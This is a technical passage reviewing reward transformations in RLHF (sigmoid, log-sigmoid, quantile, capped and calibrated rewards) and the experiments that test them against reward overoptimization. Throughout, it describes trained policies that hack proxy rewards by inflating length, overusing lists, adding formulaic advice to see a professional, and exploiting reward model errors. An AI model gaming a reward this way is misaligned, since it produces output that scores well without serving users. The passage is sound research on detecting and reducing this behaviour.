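Maximizing a probability is different from maximizing its logarithm. Raising a response's chance of winning from 1% to 10% adds 0.09 to the sigmoid reward, the same as raising it from 50% to 59%. In the log-sigmoid reward, the first improvement is worth about 14 times as much as the second. The log-sigmoid therefore gives a policy a much stronger incentive to improve its worst responses.

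Fu and colleagues also give a statistical argument for the sigmoid. A simulated judge could compare each response with the reference and return 1 with probability σ(r − r_ref) and 0 otherwise. Training on these votes would push the policy in the same direction on average as training on the sigmoid reward, but with more noise. They prove that the sigmoid reward gives the least noisy updates of any reward with the same average as the votes.

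The raw, capped and log-sigmoid rewards generally don't meet that condition because their averages differ from the sigmoid's, so the theorem doesn't compare the sigmoid with them. For someone who has already decided to maximize the win rate, the theorem is a good reason to use the probability instead of random votes.

### Quantiles among reference responses

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid rewards still depend on how far apart the scores are. Quantiles depend only on their order. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, define the quantile reward of a response as

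q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), where y′ is a random response from the base policy.

The difference between two responses' quantile rewards is roughly the probability that the base policy writes a response that scores between them. If it almost never writes anything that scores above 10, responses with scores of 10 and 1,000 get nearly the same reward. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the same reward with ties counted as half, and prove that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged, so applying a sigmoid first would not affect it.

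If no two responses have the same score, the quantile rewards of base-policy responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model. This makes β comparable across reward models with different scales, as Matrenok and colleagues note. It also gives an exact formula for the total that normalizes the optimal policy:

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the base policy by exp(q/β)/Z. When β is small, this factor is at most about 1/β, which the highest-scoring response reaches at q = 1. With β = 0.1, a response that the base policy writes once in a million times would appear at most about once in 100,000, however high its proxy reward.

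Raw scores come with no such guarantee. Suppose the base policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β is again 0.1. The average score under the optimal policy is then 10 standard deviations above the base policy's average, a level the base policy almost never reaches. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z would take about 10⁴⁰ samples, because very rare responses with very high scores account for most of Z.

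Quantiles also describe best-of-n exactly. According to Balashankar and colleagues, best-of-n with no ties multiplies the probability of a response at quantile q by n · q^(n − 1). For n = 10, the factor is 10 for the best response and about 0.02 for a median one. Matrenok and colleagues describe the optimal policy for training on quantile rewards as approximately best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, so β = 0.1 gives roughly best-of-11.

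Like the sigmoid reward averaged over several references, the quantile compares a response with samples from the base policy. But it counts each comparison as a win or a loss rather than as a probability, which can make it more sensitive to small differences in score. If every reference response scores between 1.00 and 1.02, a response that scores 1.05 gets the maximum quantile reward of 1, but a sigmoid reward of only about 0.51. The quantile limits the influence of extreme scores but can magnify small ranking errors among ordinary responses.

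Developers estimate quantiles from a limited number of sampled responses. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt, and Balashankar and colleagues used 100. A bound given by Balashankar and colleagues implies that, with 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that every estimate for a prompt is within about 0.14 of the true quantile. With three samples, the reward can take only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Every response that scores above the best sample gets 1, so an estimated quantile also acts as a cap at the best sample's score, which differs between prompts.

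## Experiments with rewards measured against reference responses

The log-sigmoid reward combines a reference response, which sets the zero point for each prompt, with a curve that flattens above that point. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compared this combination with the raw proxy reward. Other teams kept the reference but removed or replaced the curve, and their results give some idea of which part helps.

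### Training on the log-sigmoid reward

The team used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which have 44,000 and 42,000 examples respectively. Each example is a conversation with a digital assistant, two candidate replies to the last message, and a label for the reply that people preferred. The team used half of each dataset to train a reward model and the other half for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the reward models from T5-base, a small language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred helpfulness replies. They then used PPO to train one series of policies on raw rewards and another on log-sigmoid rewards, with six to eight values of the KL coefficient β in each series.

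The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the scores of base-policy responses to each prompt. To estimate it, the team sampled 64 of these responses per prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They assumed the scores were normally distributed, which let them calculate the percentile from these two numbers.

Two models judged the policies. The first was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A helpfulness response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses, and the threshold for harmlessness was the 95th percentile. The second was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which picked the better of two responses, one from the trained policy and one from the base policy. To cancel out any preference for the first or second position, the team showed it both orders,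 sampled eight verdicts for each, and took the majority.

Both judges gave the log-sigmoid policies higher win rates at every KL divergence. The paper presents the win rates as curves, without exact figures.

The T5-XXL measure for helpfulness somewhat favors the log-sigmoid reward, because its threshold is the same percentile used as the reference in training. A policy trained on raw rewards can raise its average score by improving responses that already beat the threshold, which adds nothing to its win rate. The threshold probably doesn't explain the result, because the team found consistent results with other percentiles and the PaLM 2 judge compared responses with ordinary samples, but any win rate ignores how large each win is.

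Since the advantage appears at equal KL divergence, slower training alone can't explain it. The team had to weaken the KL penalty for the log-sigmoid policies to reach the same KL divergences as with raw rewards. For helpfulness, β was between about 0.02 and 0.14 for the log-sigmoid policies, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 for raw rewards. The outlier account predicts this advantage, but so does any explanation in which the log-sigmoid policy improves more for the same KL divergence.

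### High scores, low scores and neglected prompts

At about the same KL divergence, the log-sigmoid policy produced fewer responses with very high or very low proxy rewards. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues interpret the drop in very high rewards as less reward hacking and the drop in very low rewards as less "underfitting", their term for training's failure to improve responses to some prompts.

The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the higher win rates. Suppose the raw-reward policy wins on 70 of 100 prompts and the log-sigmoid policy on 78. The extra eight wins could come from prompts where the raw-reward policy had produced a bad response that the reward model overrated, or from prompts where it had barely improved on the base policy. The second kind of win could occur even if the reward model made no mistakes, since a policy that gains little reward from improving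 already good answers may improve more on other prompts. Separating the two would require win rates broken down by how the raw-reward policy scored on each prompt.

Another analysis gives more direct evidence of hacking. The team sorted responses into 20 bins by proxy reward and looked at the T5-XXL scores in each bin. Training on the log-sigmoid reward reduced the signs of overoptimization, most clearly in the bins with high proxy rewards. This supports the idea that raw rewards lead policies to exploit errors among high-scoring responses. It also means that responses with the same proxy reward can be overrated by different amounts, depending on which reward the policy was trained on, so a high score doesn't by itself make a response bad.

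The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of extreme scores, because the log-sigmoid reward starts to flatten well inside the normal range. About 15% of the base policy's responses score above the reference. Suppose the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. About one base-policy response in 44 scores at least two standard deviations above the mean, so such scores aren't extreme. Yet at two standard deviations, another point of proxy reward adds only about 0.08 to the log-sigmoid reward. A transformation that flattens the reward at ordinary scores could reduce overoptimization under either account.

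### Lists and advice to see a professional

The raw-reward helpfulness policies too often formatted their answers as lists, and the raw-reward harmlessness policies too often told users to consult a doctor, psychologist, lawyer or other professional. Both patterns were much less common in the log-sigmoid policies.

These patterns fit the outlier account poorly, because chat models often write lists and advice to see a doctor is often right. A more natural explanation is that the reward model somewhat overrates these patterns wherever they appear, and training adds them to more and more responses. The broad-misalignment account requires this kind of shared error.

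The log-sigmoid can discourage such a pattern even when no scores are extreme. Suppose that turning an answer into a list adds 1 to its proxy reward. With raw rewards, the policy gains 1 from the list whatever the answer's quality. With the log-sigmoid reward, it gains 0.92 if the answer starts 3 points below the reference, but only 0.03 if it starts 3 points above. The policy therefore has almost no reason to add lists to good answers, though it still has a reason to add them to weak ones.

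The outlier account fits the later stages of training better. At a KL divergence of about 14, the harmlessness policy trained on raw rewards gave similar responses to different questions, such as advice to see a therapist. This advice is ordinary, but the base policy would seldom give it in response to most of those questions.

The way the team found the harmlessness pattern also limits the comparison. They ran a topic analysis on the raw-reward policy's responses at that KL divergence and found one dominant topic. They took the words for professions, including "therapist", "lawyer" and "police", from the topic's 50 most frequent words and counted each policy's responses that contained any of them. Because the words came from the raw-reward policy's responses, the count would have missed a different shortcut if the log-sigmoid policy had developed one. The count also includes responses in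 which the advice was appropriate.

### The reference without the curve, and the curve without the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also tested each part of the transformation alone. Centering alone gave about the same results as raw rewards, while the log-sigmoid without centering gave worse results.

Both results agree with theory. Centering alone leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but without centering, the curve shrinks reward differences much more on some prompts than on others. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 5 and 6, and the responses to another score −6 and −5. The better response then earns an extra 0.004 on the first prompt and an extra 0.996 on the second, about 235 times as much. The first prompt would have almost no effect on training, even though the original scores differ by one point on both prompts.

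The uncentered log-sigmoid still caps rewards, at 0. If capping extreme scores were enough to improve training, this version should have helped too. Its failure suggests that the cap has to suit each prompt's ordinary range of scores. It doesn't refute the outlier account, because the lost learning on some prompts could have outweighed a real benefit from removing extreme scores.

The study tested only the log-sigmoid curve, so it could not show whether another curve would work as well. Fu and colleagues later tested this.

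### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

The team also trained policies on both rewards at once, and these experiments show a benefit that has little to do with hacking. A response counted as a win only if T5-XXL scored it above the base policy's median on both properties. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards.

Adding the log-sigmoid rewards gave better results than the weighted sum in best-of-n sampling, with n up to 191, and in PPO at low KL divergence. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues point out that policies this close to the base policy have little opportunity for hacking. They attribute the improvement mainly to the log-sigmoid sum favoring responses that do well on both properties.

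At high KL divergence the advantage was much larger, and the baseline's performance declined. The team thinks adding raw rewards makes hacking worse because the weighted sum encourages responses with very high harmlessness scores, and the policy then exploits the helpfulness reward model more heavily to keep helpfulness scores up. The advantage at high KL divergence therefore comes from both less hacking and a better rule for adding rewards.

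### Subtracting a reference score without a bound

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled up to five reference responses to each prompt from the base policy. They subtracted the average score of these responses from the proxy reward, without applying a curve or cap. Extreme scores can therefore still produce extreme rewards. For example, if the average is 2, a response that scores 50 gets a reward of 48.

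They trained policies based on Llama 7B with PPO and compared them with policies from ordinary PPO, using two publicly available reward models as judges. The contrastive policies had these win rates:

| Training data | Win rate according to UltraRM | Win rate according to PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 54.4% | 77.2% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| Safety dialogues | 51.8% | 76.3% |

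Both judges were trained on the same preference dataset, but on two of the three tasks, one measured a large improvement and the other a small one. The team also had GPT-4 compare responses, and human annotators decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. On 100 harmlessness prompts, the contrastive policy won 32.4% of comparisons, lost 14.7%, and tied the rest.

Shen and colleagues changed more than the zero point, which may explain why they saw these gains when centering alone made no difference. The PPO implementation they started from divides rewards by their running standard deviation. They noticed that this standard deviation grew during training, so the rewards shrank and learning slowed. Removing the division improved performance. If the ordinary PPO baseline kept the division, as the description of the method suggests, part of the gain may come from removing it.

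Shen and colleagues also multiplied each contrastive reward by the ratio of the average raw reward to the average contrastive reward. If those averages are 5 and 1, the factor is 5, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01. Adding 10 to every raw score would raise the factor to 15 without changing the reward model's preferences. They used a β of 0.05 throughout and neither matched nor reported KL divergences, so their policies may have won partly by moving further from the base policy.

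The paper also argues that contrastive rewards give less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. The argument uses a simplified reward of 0 or 1. Let p be the probability that the policy writes a good response, c₀ the probability that the reward model gives a bad response 1, and c₁ the probability that it gives a good response 0. The expected contrastive reward contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, which shrinks as errors become more common. But the expected raw reward is

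c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁) · p,

so an improvement in p is already multiplied by the same factor. With both error rates at 20%, raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.06 to the expected reward, with or without a fixed reference score. The subtraction therefore provides no extra protection against an unreliable reward model in this case.

The paper also suggests that training becomes less noisy, which is a more plausible benefit. Score levels differ arbitrarily between prompts, and PPO's critic has to learn them. Subtracting the average reference score for each prompt removes much of this variation, so the critic has less to learn. A single reference response gives only a rough estimate of a prompt's usual score, and on the Anthropic data the win rate against ordinary PPO, according to UltraRM, rose from 49.2% with one reference response to 52.4% with three and 54.4% with five.

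Contrastive rewards also tended to improve results more on prompts where the base policy had scored poorly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues likewise found fewer very low scores with the log-sigmoid reward. Improving results on prompts the policy handles poorly may therefore not require flattening high scores.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a project on empathetic conversation, compares training with and without a reference response and tracks hacking during training. When the policy trained on raw scores from WorldPM, a preference model that outputs a single number, the reward rose rapidly after about 3,000 samples and responses became much longer. The hack began with an ordinary feature, length, which the policy exaggerated. Scoring responses against a high-quality reference answer reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it. The run without a reference used unscaled scores, so the two runs may have differed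 in the scale of their rewards as well as in the zero point.

### Calibrating scores against 100 responses

Balashankar and colleagues adjusted the whole range of scores on each prompt. They used a small version of PaLM 2 for both the policy and the reward model, and a larger version, trained on the same kind of preference data, as the judge. To check whether the raw scores needed adjusting, they scored 100 base-policy responses to each of ten prompts and compared each score with the response's rank. The average difference was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the square, cube or square root of every score left it above 0.15, because the errors varied between prompts. Using quantiles to adjust the scores for each prompt separately reduced it to 0.02.

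For most of their training runs, they used a simpler approximation that matches only the median. If r is a response's score and m is the median score of the 100 reference responses, the calibrated reward is

r raised to the power log 0.5 / log m.

A response with the median score always gets 0.5. The formula gives rewards between 0 and 1 only if the original scores already lie in that range, so the comparison is between two bounded rewards, and any improvement must come from something other than adding a bound.

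Calibration can widen or narrow the gap between high scores, depending on the median. If the median is 0.8, scores of 0.90 and 0.99 become 0.72 and 0.97, so the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.25. If the median is 0.2, the same scores become 0.96 and 0.996, and the gap shrinks to 0.04. Calibration therefore strengthens the incentive to pursue the highest scores on some prompts and weakens it on others.

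Balashankar and colleagues trained policies with values of β from 0.01 to 0.09 and plotted win rate against KL divergence. Calibrated rewards gave higher win rates than uncalibrated ones at the same KL divergence. They also did better than two other methods designed to maximize win rate. As with contrastive rewards, a single reference response helped little. Estimating the median from three to seven responses gave modest gains, and using 100 worked best. Matching other points as well as the median improved the results further.

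On ordinary win rate, calibration performed about as well as a version of GRPO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from putting rewards for different prompts on a common scale, which GRPO also does, though by a different method.

In a further experiment, the team used a bounded reward that emphasizes high scores instead of flattening them. They wanted a policy that would do well when users draw four responses and keep the best one, so they trained on exp(10q), where q is the calibrated reward. Raising q from 0.9 to 1.0 increases this reward about 55 times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Calibrated training improved best-of-4 win rates on helpfulness by 8–12% over uncalibrated rewards, and the exponential version did best. The goal was best-of-4 rather than ordinary win rate, and the reward still had an upper limit, but the result shows that a policy can improve when training puts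 more weight on the top of the reward model's ranking.

The paper also includes a test of reward hacking. The team added "Sure" to the start of preferred responses in the helpfulness training data and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of preferred responses in the harmlessness data. They then tested reward models on pairs in which the worse response had the phrase. Calibrated reward models chose the better response more often than uncalibrated ones.

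The test used a calibration loss that applies to individual responses, which can change what the reward model learns. Calibrating a finished reward model with quantiles or the median formula could not have produced this result. Both preserve the order of the scores, so the model would still prefer the same response in each pair, apart from ties. The test measures how well reward models resist a misleading phrase. It doesn't show whether a calibrated reward keeps a policy from exploiting one, because the team trained no policies.

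## Experiments with clipped, rescaled and sigmoid rewards

Fu and colleagues trained policies on several transformed rewards in one setup, so the results can be compared directly. A running clip removes outliers, while standardization and min-max rescaling leave them in place. If extreme scores cause overoptimization, the running clip should beat the other two. Instead it failed completely, and min-max rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid reward.

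### The training runs

The team used two pretrained models, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, and two preference datasets. UltraFeedback-Binarized had about 33,000 training examples after filtering, and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data had 43,000. The main results come from Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on preferred responses to get the base policy, and trained a reward model of the same size with about 70% accuracy.

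They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts, with a KL coefficient of 0.005, and evaluated ten checkpoints. For every method, including training on the raw reward, they subtracted 0.01 from the proxy reward for each token beyond 300, so a 500-token response lost 2 points before any transformation. Even so, the average response length on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, more than doubled with the raw reward, more than tripled with the running clip, and grew by about a third with the sigmoid reward.

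DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged each policy's responses against the base policy's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Reward | Win rate after one epoch | Length-controlled win rate after one epoch | Length-controlled win rate at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.37% | 0.10% | 70.5% |
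| Running clip | 0% | 0% | 70.6% |
| Standardized | 0.12% | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Log-sigmoid | 53.8% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Min-max | 70.9% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 75.4% | 70.8% | 69.4% |

After one epoch, the sigmoid policy led the min-max policy by 4.4 points, less than the 5 points given in the paper's abstract. MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, produced a similar ranking. The sigmoid policy scored 5.06, the min-max policy 4.88, the log-sigmoid policy 4.82, the base policy 4.56 and the raw-reward policy 1.93.

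### Equal peaks and different declines

The sigmoid reward has no advantage at the best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its win rate on their own test set and evaluated it on AlpacaEval, where all methods scored between about 69% and 72%. Small differences in this range probably mean little, since the sigmoid policy's final checkpoint, for example, scored higher than the one selected as its best.

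Training on the raw reward therefore produced a policy about as good as any other, but further training made it much worse. A developer with a reliable judge could have stopped at the peak without transforming the reward. The sigmoid reward is useful mainly because it makes it less important when training stops.

The broad-misalignment account easily explains equal peaks. If the reward model misranks ordinary responses, an increasing transformation preserves those mistakes and should not raise the peak much. But the outlier account can also explain equal peaks if policies find the badly overrated responses only after the peak.

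The log-sigmoid result seems to conflict with earlier experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, in which the log-sigmoid reward beat the raw reward at every KL divergence. Their KL coefficients may explain much of the difference, since those for helpfulness were 4 to 28 times the coefficient used here. Even with this lower coefficient, the log-sigmoid policy finished far ahead of the raw-reward policy.

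The log-sigmoid and sigmoid rewards both flatten high scores, but their final win rates differ by more than 20 points, so removing extreme scores can't fully explain the sigmoid's success. The log-sigmoid's higher reference, or its stronger incentive to improve weak responses, may also matter.

Fu and colleagues then extended training to two epochs for the three best-performing methods: the sigmoid reward, min-max rescaling and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models and had reached a win rate of 63.2% after one epoch. Only the sigmoid policy kept its high win rate.

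The sigmoid reward did not prevent hacking in every setting. With Llama3-8B on the Anthropic data, the policy's win rate stayed above 60% from about step 10,000 to step 30,000, but signs of hacking appeared before the end of the first epoch. The team suspects this happened because the sigmoid was approaching its upper limit. In the January 2026 revision of the paper, they describe hacking as unavoidable if training continues long enough, which would mean that the sigmoid delays overoptimization but does not remove its cause.

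### Removing outliers relative to the current policy

The running clip keeps every reward within one standard deviation of the running mean. If scores were normally distributed, about 16% of responses would reach the upper limit. No single response could then have a reward far above the rest, but the final win rate was still 0%.

This is strong evidence against one version of the outlier account, in which a few enormous scores in each batch of responses pull the policy in the wrong direction, because the clip would have removed their influence from the start. A policy can evidently collapse even when it is trained only toward scores slightly above its own average.

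The result is weaker evidence about whether responses that are extreme relative to the base policy cause overoptimization. The clip's limits rise with the policy's average score, so a score that would have been extreme at the start of training can later go unclipped. Testing whether such responses are the cause requires a fixed limit.

Fu and colleagues also tested a method that penalized large scores while training the reward model, and it too ended with a win rate of 0%. That penalty applies only to scores on the reward model's training data, however, so the model could still give high scores to unfamiliar responses during PPO.

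### Two linear transformations with opposite results

Standardization and min-max rescaling are both linear, so at any moment in training neither changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The policy trained on standardized rewards had a final win rate of 0.12%, compared with 70.9% for the policy trained on min-max rescaled rewards. Neither transformation removes outliers, so outlier removal can't explain the difference.

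A stronger effective KL penalty is a more likely explanation, although Fu and colleagues did not test it directly. Min-max rescaling makes the effective penalty stronger than standardization does because it divides rewards by the range of scores instead of their standard deviation. For several thousand normally distributed scores, the range is about seven times the standard deviation, and a few outliers would make the ratio larger. Fu and colleagues also normalized PPO's advantages, so dividing the rewards mainly reduced their weight relative to the KL penalty, not the overall size of the updates.

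In a separate experiment, the team trained on raw rewards and raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1. The proxy reward fell and the win rate rose, so a stronger penalty alone might account for most of the gap between the two linear methods.

If min-max rescaling worked by effectively strengthening the KL penalty, its success was unrelated to its bounds. Its later failure in the two-epoch run would also be unsurprising, because a stronger KL penalty slows the policy's movement but does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

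### A fixed ceiling and the shape of the curve

A fixed ceiling, unlike the running clip, stays in place as the policy changes. When Fu and colleagues capped proxy rewards at 5, overoptimization decreased. This fits the outlier account better than the failure of the running clip does, but raising β had a similar effect without any ceiling. Interpreting the result as evidence about outliers would require knowing how often the base policy's responses score above 5 and whether the benefit remains at equal KL divergence.

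The sigmoid policy had a higher win rate throughout than the policy trained with a stronger penalty (β = 0.1), although their proxy rewards were similar. At the same average proxy reward, the sigmoid policy apparently wrote better responses. The comparison doesn't match the policies on KL divergence, so it doesn't show whether the sigmoid policy also improved more for the same divergence from the base policy.

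The team's tests of other curves suggest that a bound is not enough either. One bounded curve, also applied to centered rewards, rose slowly near the reference and faster at higher scores. Its win rate was lower than the sigmoid's early in training, and signs of hacking appeared later. Like the sigmoid, this curve limits how much an extreme score can add, but it gives the policy more reward than the sigmoid does for moving from good scores to very high ones.

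Curves that start steeply and then flatten all performed about equally well, as long as they used centered rewards. The team tried the ordinary sigmoid, versions two and three times as steep, the hyperbolic tangent, and a polynomial approximation of the sigmoid. The ordinary sigmoid reaches 0.95 at about 3 points above the reference, while the steepest version does so at about 1 point. Many ordinary responses might score 1 point above a reference drawn from the base policy. If removing extreme scores were all that mattered, the curve would not need to flatten so early, although flattening it early evidently did little harm.

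The centered sigmoid worked about as well with one reference response as with ten. It did much worse without any reference, as the uncentered log-sigmoid did in experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues.

These results suggest that transformed rewards help by weakening the incentive to keep raising the score once responses are moderately better than the reference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly groups bounded rewards with KL penalties and early stopping as methods that limit how far strong optimization can amplify small errors in a proxy.

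### The threshold near 6

The policies trained on raw, standardized, clipped and log-sigmoid rewards all began to show hacking when their average proxy reward reached about 6. The min-max and sigmoid policies showed no hacking in the first epoch, and their average proxy rewards never passed that level. Fu and colleagues conclude that a given reward model has a threshold above which its scores stop being meaningful.

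The threshold of 6 is an average over the policy's responses, so it doesn't show that an individual response becomes unreliable as soon as it scores above 6. A few extreme scores seem unlikely to explain the threshold. They could raise the average to 6, as when 99 responses score 4 and one scores 204, but they would have to do so at the onset of hacking under four different rewards. Also, by the end of training the raw-reward policy almost never beat the base policy, so nearly all of its responses must have deteriorated.

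When the policy's average reward reaches 6, the level where hacking began, a typical response already scores above the ceiling of 5. The ceiling then limits typical scores as well as rare high ones, which removes most of the incentive for the whole policy to reach that level. If unusual responses caused the decline, they must already have been becoming common.

Implied preference probabilities were no longer calibrated above about 0.8, which supports a similar interpretation. The win rate dropped suddenly beyond that point, but the sigmoid policy largely avoided the drop because its implied probability stayed lower.

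A few extreme scores can greatly raise an average proxy reward but barely change an average probability. If 100 responses each have a 50% chance of beating the reference, giving one of them an enormous score raises the average probability only from 0.50 to 0.505. The comparison with win rates implies that 0.8 is an average over the policy's responses. If so, most responses must score above the reference by the time calibration fails, though not necessarily far above it.

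Neither number is a general rule for choosing a cap. The overall level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so an equally accurate model could have its threshold at −2 or 60. A threshold in implied probability avoids this problem but still depends on the reward model and the reference responses.

### Proxy points

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, had already described a similar threshold. They call it a proxy point, the value of the proxy reward beyond which further increases lower the true reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations, using two proxy rewards. One was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a human reply. The other measured whether the line had the same intent as the human reply, such as asking a question or giving information.

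The true reward was the average of several other automatic measures of lexical quality and diversity. PPO was used to maximize each proxy separately, without a KL penalty and with five random seeds each. In both cases, the true reward rose and then fell. METEOR scores cannot exceed 1, and their averages in these runs were roughly between 0.18 and 0.23, so the fall did not require enormous scores. However, the automatic measures used for the true reward are a weaker substitute for human judgment than a large gold reward model.

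The two proxy points also depended on each other. A surface fitted to true reward as a function of both proxies peaked at different values from the proxy points found for each proxy separately. A safe level for METEOR therefore depends on the level of the intent reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a proxy is reliable up to a fixed score and unreliable above it.

Moskovitz and colleagues used proxy points as targets for the policy's average rewards. In one version of their method, training keeps the policy as close as possible to the base policy while holding each average reward at its target. Each reward has a weight that rises when the average is below the target and falls when it is above. The weight multiplies every score from that reward equally, whereas a cap changes only the extreme scores. They report that their constrained methods improved the true reward, which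 shows that limiting the average can help without flattening extreme scores.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested constrained PPO, which tries to hold the average proxy reward near a threshold. They used learned reward models, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, three smaller proxy models and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward stayed near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. They conclude that the proxy reward alone may not show when overoptimization begins.

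This can happen because two policies with the same average proxy reward can write very different responses. Dai and colleagues divided responses by whether they contained any token not expected in the reward model's training data, then compared each response with one from the initial policy. The proxy and gold models agreed on 75.9% of comparisons for responses without such tokens, but only 58.1% for responses with them. The share of responses with unexpected tokens grew during training. A policy can therefore move toward responses that the reward model scores less accurately while its average proxy reward stays the same.

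A threshold in average proxy reward is best understood as a marker of how far a particular training run has gone. In the runs by Fu and colleagues, the performance of four methods began to decline at about the same average proxy reward, but another method could reach that average with better or worse responses.

### A plain cap and a threshold reward

Capping has a drawback when the reward model ranks the best responses correctly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, studied this by asking which bounded reward would be best for users if the original scores measured their preferences exactly. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a developer first commits to a reward between 0 and some limit B, and the language model then responds with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective.

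If rewards must lie between 0 and B, the reward that serves users best is a threshold reward, which gives B to every response above a certain score and 0 to every response below it. Raising the reward of one response slightly makes the policy write that response more often and all the others less often. This helps users if the response is better than the policy's current average and hurts them if it is worse. The developer should therefore raise every above-average response's reward to B and lower every below-average response's reward to 0. The right threshold for a prompt is the average quality that the policy reaches when it optimizes the resulting reward.

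Their example has two responses to a political question. The base policy gives a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, training on those values raises the share of neutral answers to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead would raise the share to 69% and the average value to 1.69. Capping the user's values at 1 would give both answers the same reward, so the share would stay at 10% and the average value at 1.10.

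With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in score can make the reward jump, so the team mostly used a smoother version, B · σ(α(r − m)), where m is the threshold for the prompt and α controls the steepness. This is a scaled sigmoid reward with the threshold in place of the reference score.

They tested it by steering a fixed model, Qwen3-8B, as it wrote, without training the policy. One steering method, ARGS, scores the likeliest next tokens with the reward model and adds the result to their log-probabilities. The other, controlled decoding, uses a separate network to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. On prompts from a dataset of Reddit posts, the average proxy rewards were:

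| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Raw | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth threshold at the average sampled score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Smooth threshold at the calculated optimum | 3.40 | 3.37 |

With controlled decoding, capping the reward removed nearly all the improvement over the base policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of distinctions among good responses, since a capped reward can give an excellent response the same score as an acceptable one. With ARGS, however, the capped reward did slightly better than the raw one.

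The same reward model guided the writing and scored the results, so this comparison measures success at raising the proxy reward. A cap could lower this score by preventing the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The comparison therefore shows what capping may lose if the high scores are accurate, but it doesn't test their accuracy.

In another experiment, the team steered the same model with ARGS on the Anthropic data, at four values of 1/β from 0.5 to 2, and used GPT-4 as an independent judge to compare 300 of the responses with the base policy's. The raw reward caused no hacking at 0.5, but at higher values it raised the proxy reward while reducing the share of wins and ties to below 40%. Capping the reward at 5 or 2 gave lower proxy rewards but more wins and ties, and with a cap of 2 there was no hacking even at the strongest setting.

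The cap of 2 probably affected many ordinary responses as well as those with extreme scores. In the team's main experiments with the same model and dataset, the base policy's finished responses averaged 2.76, though ARGS applies the cap to unfinished responses, which may score lower. The cap also limits how far the reward can move the policy at a given β, so its success is compatible with either account of the reward model's errors.

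The team also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the reward model's scores while steering with ARGS. On the Anthropic data, the average noise-free score fell from 3.23 to 3.14 with the raw reward and from 3.33 to 3.31 with the smooth threshold. On the Reddit data, noise did not lower the score with either reward. Independent errors of this size had little effect on the score even without a bound. The noise had no systematic pattern for the policy to exploit and rarely produced very large errors, so the test doesn't rule out either the broad-misalignment account or the outlier account.

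## Other ways a transformed reward can reduce overoptimization

Besides flattening extreme scores, a transformed reward limits how far the policy can move from the base policy, makes PPO's updates less noisy, and shifts effort away from prompts that the policy already answers well. Any of these effects could reduce overoptimization even if no response had an extreme score. These possibilities cast doubt on two premises of the outlier account, that transformed rewards work by flattening extreme scores and that those scores caused the overoptimization.

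### A limit on how far the policy can move

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's responses. If every reward lies between 0 and B, then exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and exp(B/β), so no response can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained and base policies' probabilities, taken over the trained policy's responses, so it is at most B/β.

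Real training doesn't reach the exact solution, but a similar limit holds for any policy that does at least as well as the base policy on the penalized objective. For such a policy,

β · KL ≤ average reward of the trained policy − average reward of the base policy.

The right-hand side can't exceed B. For the sigmoid reward it can't exceed 0.5, because on average a base-policy response beats a second one to the same prompt half the time.

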